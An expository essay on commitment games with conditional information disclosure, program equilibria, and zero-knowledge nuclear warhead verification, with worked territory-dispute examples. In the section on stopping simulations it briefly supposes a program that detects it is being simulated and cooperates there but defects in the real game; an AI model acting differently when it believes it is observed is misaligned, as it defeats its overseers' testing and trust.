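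Unraveling works for strength because every country wants others to think it strong, so country 1 can respond to silence by assuming weakness. It fails for the weak point because locations have no such ranking. A country whose weak point is in the north would like country 1 to look in the south, and vice versa. Whichever location country 1 assumed after silence, countries with a weak point in the other would prefer to stay silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full unraveling if there is no such cycle, in which each type would rather be mistaken for the next.

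### Proving strength alone

Suppose instead that the inspectors can confirm country 2's strength without learning where its weak point is. Inspection then poses no risk to a strong country. Country 1 offers it slightly more than 0.5 and does not attack, since it would still have to guess where the weak point is. A weak country stays silent and accepts 0.1, and country 1 does not attack it either. There is no war, and country 1 averages 0.82, again leaving aside the extra 0.01. Almost all of the benefit goes to country 1, so the inspecting country has the stronger reason to want an inspection that reveals less to it.

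The remaining secret is harmless because the division of the territory depends only on strength. Country 1 never has to ask about the weak point, so country 2 cannot gain by lying about it. DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this to players who can reveal any part of their types and can make conditional commitments, but cannot make disclosure itself conditional. After unraveling ends, such players can reach an efficient outcome that gives everyone at least what they could secure alone, if nobody could gain by lying about whatever is still hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open the question of when unraveling will leave only harmless secrets.

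It does not always do so. In one of their examples, from work by Kovenock and colleagues, two firms bid for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both firms pay their bids, as in lobbying and patent races. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each may reveal its value before bidding. In one equilibrium, neither reveals anything, and a firm with value $s$ bids $s^2/2$. A firm with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18, wins 60 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.18. The winner's value averages 2/3 and the two bids together average 1/3, so the firms spend half of what the prize is worth on competing for it.

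The two firms could keep nearly all of that money if both revealed their values and the firm with the lower value bid nothing, leaving the other to win with a token bid. Before learning the other's value, each firm would expect to gain from this arrangement. But once the values were revealed, the firm with the lower value could outbid the token bid and take the prize. The firms would therefore also need a commitment that the one with the lower value would not bid.

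Even when partial disclosure would be enough, players may find it hard to prove some facts without revealing others they want to hide. Clifton distinguishes players who have no incentive to disclose from players who are unable to. The territory dispute falls between the two, because country 2 wants to prove its strength and can do so by disclosing everything, but has no way to prove only the part it wants known. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect advanced AI systems to face similar problems if they can prove things about themselves only by sharing their source code or all the parameters of a neural network, since the other side might find something there to exploit. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a physical version of the problem, where they need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

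## Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

A strong country 2 keeps inspectors out because country 1 would use their report to attack country 2's weak point. If country 1 had already made a binding commitment not to attack, country 2 could safely let the inspectors in. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops a general theory of such bargains, in which players prove their types only to those whose commitments meet certain terms.

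### Solving the territory dispute

Suppose each country submits a commitment device that can read the other's. Country 1's device offers 0.12 of the territory if inspectors find that country 2's army is weak and 0.55 if they find that it is strong, and it rules out a sneak attack. Country 2's device admits the inspectors and accepts the offer, but only if country 1 has submitted exactly that device. If either country submits anything else, both act as they did before, so there is no inspection, country 1 offers 0.1, and they go to war if country 2 is strong.

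| | Country 1 | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Inspection under the devices** | 0.794 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Country 2 is strong with probability 0.2, so country 1 expects 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.794. War used to break out one time in five and destroy 0.2, so avoiding it saves 0.04 on average. Country 1 gets 0.014 of this and country 2 gets 0.026.

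Neither side gains by submitting a different device. If country 1 leaves out the promise not to attack, the inspectors stay out and country 1's payoff returns to 0.78. A weak country 2 would prefer to receive 0.55, but the inspectors would see that it is weak, and if it refuses them it gets only 0.1. Country 1 learns where the weak point is, but by then its device has ruled out using the information.

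*Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) studies contracts that players can accept or refuse after exchanging information. Signing after disclosure would not work here, because country 1 could read the inspectors' report, refuse to sign and attack.

### Devices with two functions

In the general theory, each device contains two functions. The response function determines the player's action, given the other players' devices and a shared random signal. The disclosure function determines, separately for each other player, whether to prove the player's type to them. Both functions can depend on the player's own type, but the others see only which device the player submitted. Every type can submit the same device, so the choice of device need not reveal anything.

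Both functions take the other devices as input, not the decisions those devices produce, as in the commitment games of Kalai and colleagues. This avoids circular rules such as "I disclose if you disclose".

Two conditions determine what the players can achieve. A list of payoffs, one for each type of each player, is feasible if some rule $\mu$ for choosing joint actions produces it when everyone's true type is known:

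$$x_i(t_i)=\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a\mu(a\mid t)\,u_i(a;t).$$

The payoffs are interim individually rational if, for each player $i$, the others have a punishment $\tau$ such that

$$x_i(t_i)\;\ge\;\max_{a_i}\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_{a_{-i}}\tau(a_{-i}\mid t_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i};t)$$

for every type $t_i$. "Interim" refers to the stage at which players know their own types but not the others'. The right side plays the part of the minmax payoff in games without private information. The punishers can adapt $\tau$ to their own types, but the same $\tau$ has to work against every type of player $i$, because they may not know which type they are punishing.

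In the territory dispute, country 2 can hold country 1's payoff to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 by fighting no matter what it is offered. Country 1's harshest punishment is to offer nothing and attack one of the two places at random. This lowers country 2's payoff by an average of 0.15 beyond the effect of the war itself, leaving it with 0.35 if it is strong and −0.05 if it is weak. The payoffs under the treaty are well above all of these minimums.

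### The folk theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game are exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Any efficient outcome that respects the floors is therefore within reach. To show that a given list of payoffs is an equilibrium, they construct the devices:

1. The players choose a target, which is a rule $\mu$ that produces the desired payoffs. Each submits a device that recognises the others' devices by name.
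2. If everyone submits the right device, all the devices disclose their owners' types to each other. They then know every type, and use the shared signal to draw a joint action from $\mu$.
3. If player $j$ submits a different device, the remaining devices still disclose to each other, but not to $j$. Together they carry out the punishment $\tau$ against $j$.
4. Player $j$ then knows nothing about the others' types beyond the common prior, so no action can give $j$ more than the right side of the inequality above. The target gives $j$ at least that much, so $j$ has no reason to deviate.

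For the other half of the theorem, suppose an equilibrium gave some player a payoff below the floor. Whatever the others would do if this player declined to commit, at least one of the player's types would have an action with a higher payoff than the equilibrium, so that type would decline to commit and take that action. This argument requires that the other players' devices can respond to a player's failure to commit but not to the action the player will take, since otherwise they could tailor the punishment to that action.

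The theorem covers only deviations by one player at a time. The proof does not specify a response when two players switch devices together, so the result does not protect against coalitions.

### Keeping the deviator uninformed

Step 4 fails if the deviator learns the others' types. This can happen in Peters and Szentes's *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), where players write public contracts that refer to each other, much as an American state may exempt another state's residents from income tax if that state does the same. When different types write different contracts, a player who is about to deviate learns the others' types by reading their contracts.

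An example from Peters and Szentes (2009), an early draft of the same paper, shows the damage this can do. The row player privately knows which of two equally likely types they are, and the column player has no private information.

| | Type 1: Left | Type 1: Right | Type 2: Left | Type 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

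The players would like to play Top and Left when the row player is type 1, and Bottom and Right when the row player is type 2, for a payoff of 3 each. The column player has to know the type to do this, but can then get 4 by switching columns. The row player therefore needs a punishment that lowers the column player's payoff to 3 or less.

No such punishment exists once the column player knows the type. Against type 1, if the row player punishes by playing Top with probability $\pi$, the column player gets $4-\pi$ from Left and $5\pi-1$ from Right. The larger of these is lowest at $\pi = 5/6$, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. The same is true for type 2, so the column player always gains by deviating.

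A device that withholds the type from deviators solves the problem. The row player can punish with Bottom when the type is 1 and Top when it is 2. A column player who doesn't know the type then gets 4 or −1 with equal probability from either column, an average of 3/2. The threat is now strong enough to support the payoffs of 3 each.

Revealing types to a deviator does not always matter. Peters and Szentes proved that their contracts can achieve everything a central mechanism designer could if types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type and everyone's actions, as in the standard auction model. A deviator then cares about the others' types only because they help predict the others' actions, and the others can prevent this by choosing their punishment at random.

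### When players cannot prove their types

DiGiovanni and Clifton built directly on *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013), which extends a theorem from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) to games with private information. In Forges's model, players can make conditional commitments but cannot prove anything. Forges found that the equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible.

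| | How others learn a player's type | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Forges** | Claims that nobody can check | Feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible |
| **Peters and Szentes** | Public contracts that differ by type | In general, fewer than a mechanism designer could achieve |
| **DiGiovanni and Clifton** | Proof, shown only to players with the right devices | All that are feasible and interim individually rational |

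The treaty between the two countries is not incentive compatible, since a weak country would claim to be strong to get 0.55 instead of 0.12. If country 2 could only claim to be strong and not prove it, a treaty that always kept the peace would have to give both types the same share. A strong country would need at least 0.5 to be as well off as before. Country 1 would then keep at most 0.5, less than the 0.78 it expects with no treaty.

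Letting traders prove their values also removes the obstacle in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. In the example with values between 0 and 1, conditional disclosure lets them do this and also make the deals where their values differ by less than 1/4, which raises the expected gains from 9/64 to 1/6. If they kept the old price for every sale that would have happened anyway and used the midpoint between their values for the new ones, neither trader would be worse off than under the old procedure.

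The two firms bidding for a prize can benefit in the same way, because their devices can disclose both values and commit the firm with the lower value to bidding nothing. A firm with a value of 0.6 would then expect a profit of almost 0.36, compared with 0.18 when neither discloses. Without proof of the values, the firm with the lower value would claim to have the higher one.

Disclosure does not always have to depend on the other side's commitment. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers senders who would be harmed by full disclosure because a fully informed receiver would leave them with the least they would accept. The paper finds that voluntary disclosure can still achieve virtually the same payoffs as information design, in which an intermediary who knows the sender's type controls what the receiver learns. But in some equilibria, the sender does worse than if no evidence existed.

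That result assumes a worst-case type, which the receiver can suspect whenever the sender is silent, so it does not apply to country 2's weak point. Country 2 also needs country 1 to commit, because it gains nothing by binding itself to a disclosure rule if country 1 remains free to attack.

Being able to prove selected facts is not always enough either. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village can prove anything it likes about where its warriors camp on a mountain. Warriors who camp higher up are stronger, and an invader wants to land paratroopers as close to them as possible. A village with a low camp prefers to stay silent, since revealing the location would bring the paratroopers close to the village. It could reveal the location without this risk if the invader first committed to a settlement.

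### A program that discloses conditionally

The devices in the proof work only with the exact devices on an agreed list, so they are as brittle as programs that look for an exact copy of themselves. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* therefore describes a program that responds to what other programs do. This program extends Oesterheld's, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. In the new program, cooperating means both proving one's type and playing one's part in the target.

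Each program must decide which action to take and to whom to disclose. To decide, it may run the other programs, which may run it again one level deeper, and so on. A shared random signal assigns each level a number between 0 and 1, and a program can see the numbers for its own level and the next. A number counts as low if it is below ε.

The program chooses its action as follows:

1. It checks the next level's number. If that number is low, it skips to step 5.
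2. It runs the other programs to find out whether they all disclose to everyone. If any does not, it punishes.
3. If they all disclose and its own level's number is low, it plays its part in the target immediately.
4. If its own number is not low, it runs the others again to find out their actions. It plays its part if they all play theirs, and otherwise punishes.
5. If the next level's number is low, it runs a shortened version of each program's disclosure decision, which stops as soon as it tries to run another program. It plays its part if they all disclose, and otherwise punishes.

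It decides whether to disclose in a similar way:

1. If its own level's number is low, it discloses to everyone immediately.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other programs to find out both their disclosures and their actions. If they all disclose to everyone and play their parts, it does the same.
3. If not, it discloses only to players who disclose to it in return and who are carrying out the punishment. It drops the second requirement when the next level's number is low.

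The final step lets the punishers learn each other's types while usually keeping the deviator uninformed. Because the runs are shortened, the program sometimes punishes another program that would have cooperated if it had had time to finish.

### Stopping together

As in the programs of Cooper and colleagues, a shared signal keeps the simulations from multiplying without end, here by making every copy at a given level stop at the same time. Once two successive levels have low numbers, the copies there answer without simulating further. The copies one level up find that these copies cooperate, so they cooperate too, and this repeats at each level up to the original programs. The probability that a given pair of successive levels has two low numbers is ε², so such a pair is certain to occur eventually.

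A program cannot use the signal to determine which level it is on. If it could detect that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

A deviator might escape punishment if either of the first two numbers is low, so the others punish with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. If $\bar u$ is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game, the most that a player can gain by deviating is

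$$\bar u\left((1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1\right),$$

or about $0.02\,\bar u$ when ε = 0.01. The programs therefore form only an approximate equilibrium.

In the territory dispute, $\bar u$ is 1.1, the value to country 1 of the whole territory and a successful sneak attack. The bound is then about 0.022, more than the 0.014 that country 1 gains from the treaty. But the bound does not account for what a deviator loses when punished. If deviating means getting 0.78 with probability 0.98 and as much as 1.1 otherwise, country 1 expects at most 0.786, still less than 0.794. A weak country 2 expects at most slightly under 0.12, so it has no reason to deviate either, though the margin is small. At ε = 0.02, the same calculation gives up to almost 0.14 for a weak country 2, and the treaty is no longer safe on this estimate.

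As in Oesterheld's program, a smaller ε also means more simulation. It takes an average of 110 levels to get two low numbers in a row when ε = 0.1, and about 10,100 when ε = 0.01. With two players, the number of simulations can double at each level, so the programs would have to store and reuse answers to finish in practice. This should be possible for copies of the program, because all copies at the same level answer the same two questions using the same numbers.

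### Signals, programs and disclosure in one agreement

A small change to the territory dispute makes all three of the theory's remedies for failed cooperation necessary. Suppose the territory is a holy site that cannot be divided. The countries can still follow the treaty by drawing lots, with country 2 winning the whole site with probability 0.55 if it is strong and 0.12 if it is weak. Everyone's expected payoff is the same as before.

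The shared signal decides who wins the draw. The programs commit the loser to accepting the result, which a strong country would otherwise reject, and commit country 1 to not exploiting the weak point. Disclosure prevents a weak country from passing as strong to get better odds.

### Too many possible agreements

The folk theorem determines which agreements are possible, but the players still have to coordinate on one, as in Chicken. Suppose a weak country 2 gets 0.1, as before. Any share between 0.5 and 0.7 for a strong country then leaves everyone at least as well off as without a treaty. If country 1's device is set to offer 0.55 and country 2's is set to require 0.65, the devices do not match, the inspectors stay out, and a strong country goes to war.

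Some equilibria are also worse for a player than having no treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution gives country 2 a share equal to its probability of winning a war, which is 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. Country 1 then expects 0.72, less than the 0.78 it gets without devices. This is still an equilibrium because country 2 can use its device to threaten war no matter what country 1 offers, which would leave country 1 with 0.62.

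That threat works only because it is binding. Otherwise, a weak country would accept 0.11 rather than fight for 0.1. The treaty with shares of 0.12 and 0.55 needs no such threat, because both sides prefer it to going back to the way things were. This makes it a more plausible agreement between countries that are free to leave it. The original outcome, with war one time in five, is still an equilibrium.

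DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that players would need to coordinate on a target or be flexible about which targets they accept. They also acknowledge that the theory requires more transparency and stronger commitments than the institutions and AI systems of the time could provide. For example, separately trained neural networks might not be able to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers cooperated.

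A player's source code may also reveal the private type that the program is supposed to protect. One remedy is to keep the strategy code separate from the code that holds the secrets. Another is to have copies of the players read each other's code inside a sealed environment.

The theorem also depends on which devices are available. According to Celik and Peters in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Forges prevents an infinite regress of contracts about contracts by restricting what players can write. Peters and Szentes objected to choosing the permitted contracts so that they support the desired result. They instead allowed every contract that can be expressed in a formal language of arithmetic, and gave each contract a code number so that other contracts can refer to it. A contract can even respond to what another contract does, however the other is worded, but no computer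 could check this in every case.

### Agreements that do not require showing code

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that conditional devices require players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. In their alternative, agents don't have to reveal how they make decisions. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then all the agents see the combined plan and decide whether to accept it. If everyone accepts, the plan becomes binding. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

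The agents learn through trial and error what to propose and what to accept, taking into account how their proposals affect the others' willingness to agree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect when there was no agreement. Agents that trained independently ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments. In CoopEval, by contrast, contracts with payments worked best for language models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of payments in their experiments to the lack of hand-written rules about which payments to consider.

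They also tested a repeated game in which one player can gain 2 in a round only if the other loses 1. No single-round plan benefits both players, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. In a public goods game with up to ten agents, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under this system, and the agents may fail to find anything better. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. The penalty affects only what agents propose, and they remain free to reject a plan.

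This method does not yet solve the territory dispute. All the agents see the same state of the world, so none has a type to hide or prove. Their proposals also list actions without specifying how those actions should depend on the result of an inspection. Zhu and colleagues leave more complex proposals to future work.

An extended version could offer both countries a single treaty with three terms: the inspectors are admitted, the territory is divided according to their findings, and neither country attacks. Both types of country 2 would accept, so acceptance would reveal nothing about its strength. Two countries that can agree on a text need only an enforcer and a rule that nothing takes effect until both have signed. The objection to showing source code is therefore a good reason to doubt the program version, but a weaker reason to doubt conditional disclosure itself.

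## Nuclear warhead inspection and secure computation between adversaries

A treaty that admits inspectors helps both countries in the territory dispute only if the inspection itself does no harm, but inspectors who see too little cannot confirm anything. Arms negotiators have struggled with this problem since at least the 1920s. More recently, physicists and computer scientists have tried to design checks that establish one fact and reveal nothing else.

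### Transparency and security

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would often let them keep the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because monitoring close enough to remove the fear of secret cheating also exposes information that would help an attacker.

In their model, one state might secretly build new weapons, and the other might attack or build up its own forces in response. A treaty saves both sides the cost of this conflict. Let $S$ be that saving, $G$ what the first state would gain from having the new weapons, $k$ the cost of trying to build them in a given period, and $\lambda$ the chance that the attempt succeeds. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability $\tau$, and $\delta$ is the weight that states give to the next period relative to this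 one. A treaty can deter cheating only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda G-k.$$

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. The other state can reward compliance with at most $S$, and it withdraws the reward if it catches the attempt or sees the finished weapons. With $\delta = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$, $S = 1$ and $G = 4.5$, monitoring has to catch about 74 per cent of attempts. Spies and satellites that catch half of them would not be enough, but inspectors who catch 80 per cent might be.

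The treaty must also be safe for the inspected state. Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 10 in total over all periods, and conflict would give the inspecting state 5.5 and the inspected state 3.5. With the numbers above, a treaty becomes impossible once the inspectors' discoveries raise the inspecting state's payoff from conflict above about 5.7. Under any division of the 10, either the inspecting state would then do better by attacking, or the inspected state would do better by expelling the inspectors and arming. If inspection revealed nothing of military value, some treaty would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely accept as much inspection as the treaty required.

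### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because inspections could also have exposed how Saddam Hussein was protected. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to organise his overthrow. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, but on this account Iraq was protecting Saddam's security. Coe and Vaynman reject the more common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, citing a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it.

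Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft and conscripts could be turned into military forces quickly, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

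The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that better-designed inspections can help. The United States first proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there.

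The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. States in each period also had other reasons to arm, so not all of that spending can be attributed to the trade-off. Vaynman argued in a 2026 book that domestic politics also matters, because leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements. In this account, rivals that had previously expected deception agree to intensive monitoring, while those that had relied on informal understandings agree to light monitoring.

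A neutral monitor could in principle look at everything and report only whether a state had complied. The infiltrated teams in Iraq show that such a monitor can be compromised, so it would be safer if the monitor never learned the secret.

### Matching warheads without seeing inside them

American and Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to observe than warheads. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would need a way to recognise fakes, or a state could dismantle fakes and keep its real warheads. But even a brief measurement can reveal a lot about a warhead's design. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its warheads. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the publications that followed are probably the most precise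 public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the light, and the host has to trust that the device does not secretly store the data. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records secret information.

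They published a simpler version in 2014, which Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains with an analogy. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, $N$, without revealing $N$. She prepares two buckets, each containing $100 - N$ marbles. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the contents. If both buckets contain 100, he has learned nothing about $N$. If the cups held 30 and 40 marbles, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but Bob would choose the wrong pairing half the time and catch her.

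For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, such as one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host preloads several sets of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead lets many neutrons through, the preload is small, and where it blocks them, the preload is large.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which to place behind the object under test.
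4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts already in the detectors.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about the same number, $N_{\max}$, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

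Even the random variation in the counts reveals nothing. If the warhead lets through an average of $N_i$ counts at position $i$, the host preloads an average of $N_{\max} - N_i$. Both counts follow Poisson distributions, and the sum of two independent Poisson variables is also Poisson. The total count therefore has mean and variance $N_{\max}$ whatever $N_i$ was, so the inspector could have produced data with the same distribution without a warhead.

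A host with a fake warhead can prepare one set of detectors to match it, but the inspector will pair the sets with the wrong objects half the time. If the inspector always detects a wrong pairing, the host's chance of escaping detection is 50 per cent after one round and about 3 per cent after five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 per cent. Cheating is also risky for the host because a wrong pairing leaves part of the secret image visible.

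### Simulations and experiments

In simulations, the test detected that 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, were missing from a ball of concentric rings that laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. The earlier version had detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon core.

The Princeton group then built a small version with seven detectors, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. When the test object matched the reference, deviations as large as those measured would occur by chance 47 per cent of the time. Reversing the arrangement, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced deviations that would almost never occur by chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because chance would produce deviations that large 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector who rejected results below 5 per cent would have caught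 this fake, but one who used a 1 per cent threshold to reduce false alarms would have passed it.

High-energy neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in mass. A cheat could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable mixture of isotopes in the same shape. Glaser and Goldston showed in simulations that lower-energy neutrons could distinguish a sphere with 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from one with 81.2 per cent.

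Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested a different approach at MIT. They sent high-energy photons through an object and then into a foil. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own characteristic energies, and the foil re-emits what is left at those energies. Only the host knows how thick the foil is, so a weak signal could come from either a lot of uranium in the object or very little in the foil. The inspector can compare the signals from the reference and the test object but cannot interpret either one alone. The method distinguished depleted uranium from a lead substitute with high confidence. It is not fully zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the encrypted signals and not just a match or a mismatch.

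*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (May 2026) describes a more demanding comparison, in which the genuine and fake objects were both uranium plates and differed only in their isotopes. Measurements of the highly enriched plates matched each other but did not match those of the depleted plates. All these experiments used stand-ins, so they show that the physics works but not that the methods would work on a real warhead.

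Small mistakes could also leak the design. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the neutron test in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. They pointed out that an object's edges show up in the counts if it sits slightly out of place. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors display the entire preload. A tiny error repeated in every test could gradually reveal the design, even if each result looked like a match.

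One remedy is to mix the counts from all positions before anyone reads them, so that the inspector learns whether any detector's count was off but not where. Glaser and Goldston suggested instead that the inspector photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private for leaked information, and only after that may the inspector read them and compare them with the photographs. The inspector can then be sure that the host has not altered the results. But if the host may refuse to release the detectors, it could also hide a failed test, so the two sides would need to agree on what a refusal means.

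### Encrypted records and expired treaties

A test on one warhead cannot show how many warheads a country has or where they are. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving each warhead an encrypted "passport". Whenever a country moves, services or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment, whose contents the sender cannot change later and the recipient cannot read until the sender reveals them. Each new commitment links to the previous one, so nobody can rewrite a warhead's history without being detected.

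The country also sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty, for instance that the warhead did not move to a forbidden site. The other side can occasionally challenge it to open selected envelopes. The system combines American and Russian encryption standards, so it stays secure even if one country has secretly weakened its own.

The proofs show only that the records follow the rules, not that they are true. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that the two governments already keep for their own use. A government that kept false records would risk losing track of real warheads, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. This argument is reasonable for warheads already in the database but weaker for a few that a government never entered, which the neutron test would not find either.

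Neither method currently has a treaty to support. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, which lists the INF, Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties as already abandoned. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the two countries extended New START for five years in 2021. It therefore expired in February 2026, which ended the last treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is still in force, but it only commits its members to negotiate about disarmament and does not limit warheads.

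### A sealed box for software agents

The warhead test avoids measuring the secret, but software agents could let an inspector see everything and then make sure that it forgets. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's commitment device would do and what it would disclose, and report only this to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents.

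In the territory dispute, the copies could report that country 2 is strong and that both sides accept the treaty, without revealing the location of country 2's weak point outside the box. Both sides must trust that the box is sealed, but it is not a mediator because it makes no decisions. Secure multi-party computation might remove the need for that trust. It lets the parties calculate an agreed result from encrypted inputs, much as the drivers in Chicken used encryption to replace the mediator.

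*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar idea to the sale of inventions. Buyers do not want to pay for an invention before they know what it is, but once they know, they can use it without paying. Inventors who expect this keep their inventions secret, so worthwhile sales never happen. The paper proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Inside it, the seller's AI agent reveals the invention to the buyer's AI agent, which judges what it is worth. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, the buyer never sees the invention.

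The agents will sometimes make mistakes, so the buyer sets a maximum price and the seller sets minimum terms for a sale. For example, with a limit of 60 dollars, an agent that values a worthless invention at 1,000 dollars can lose at most 60 dollars. The paper finds that the arrangement still works for a broad range of errors.

### How much can go wrong

The territory dispute gives a rough idea of how reliable such methods need to be. Suppose country 1 offers 0.55 to a country that proves its strength and 0.1 to one that does not, but cannot bind itself not to attack a weak point that it discovers. A strong country gets 0.5 from war and loses 0.3 in a successful sneak attack. If the check costs it $c$ and exposes its weak point with probability $\ell$, it will agree only if

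$$c + 0.3\,\ell \le 0.05.$$

Even if the check is free, the strong country can accept at most a one-in-six chance of a leak.

Country 1 needs proof that is hard to forge. If a weak country can pass as strong with probability $f$, country 1's expected payoff is $0.81 - 0.36f$, leaving aside anything it might gain from a leak. Without any proof, it can expect 0.78 by offering everyone 0.1, so it does better to ignore the proof once $f$ exceeds 1/12. If a weak country had an even chance of passing each round of a test, the test would need at least four rounds to bring $f$ below 1/12.

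Disclosure is therefore feasible only if the check can reveal the relevant fact without revealing the dangerous one, the inspected object or code is genuine, and both sides can afford the check. They must also be able to develop it without either side losing a decisive lead in the meantime.

### Facts that are hard to separate

The sensor in the INF Treaty worked because it could identify a missile's type without revealing its inner workings. A country's strength may be harder to disclose without revealing other information. If losing one base would cripple country 2's army, an honest assessment of its strength has to take that base into account, and a country that claims to be strong may have to explain why the weakness does not matter. Clifton raises the possibility that very complex AI systems' willingness to fight depends on so many factors that the other side could learn it only by running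 resource-intensive simulations.

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. An inspector who can choose the questions freely could find the weak point among a million sites with twenty yes-or-no questions, without seeing a map. The two sides should agree beforehand on a short list of questions. In the territory dispute, one question is enough because country 1 is choosing between only two offers.

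### Genuine warheads and genuine copies

The warhead test shows only that objects are alike, and Marleau and colleagues observe that they could all be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be real. A good way to get one is to take it from a deployed missile without warning, because a country that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defences. But someone then has to guard the reference warhead between inspections. Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to authenticate it, because a full answer would require classified information about how a country handles its stockpile.

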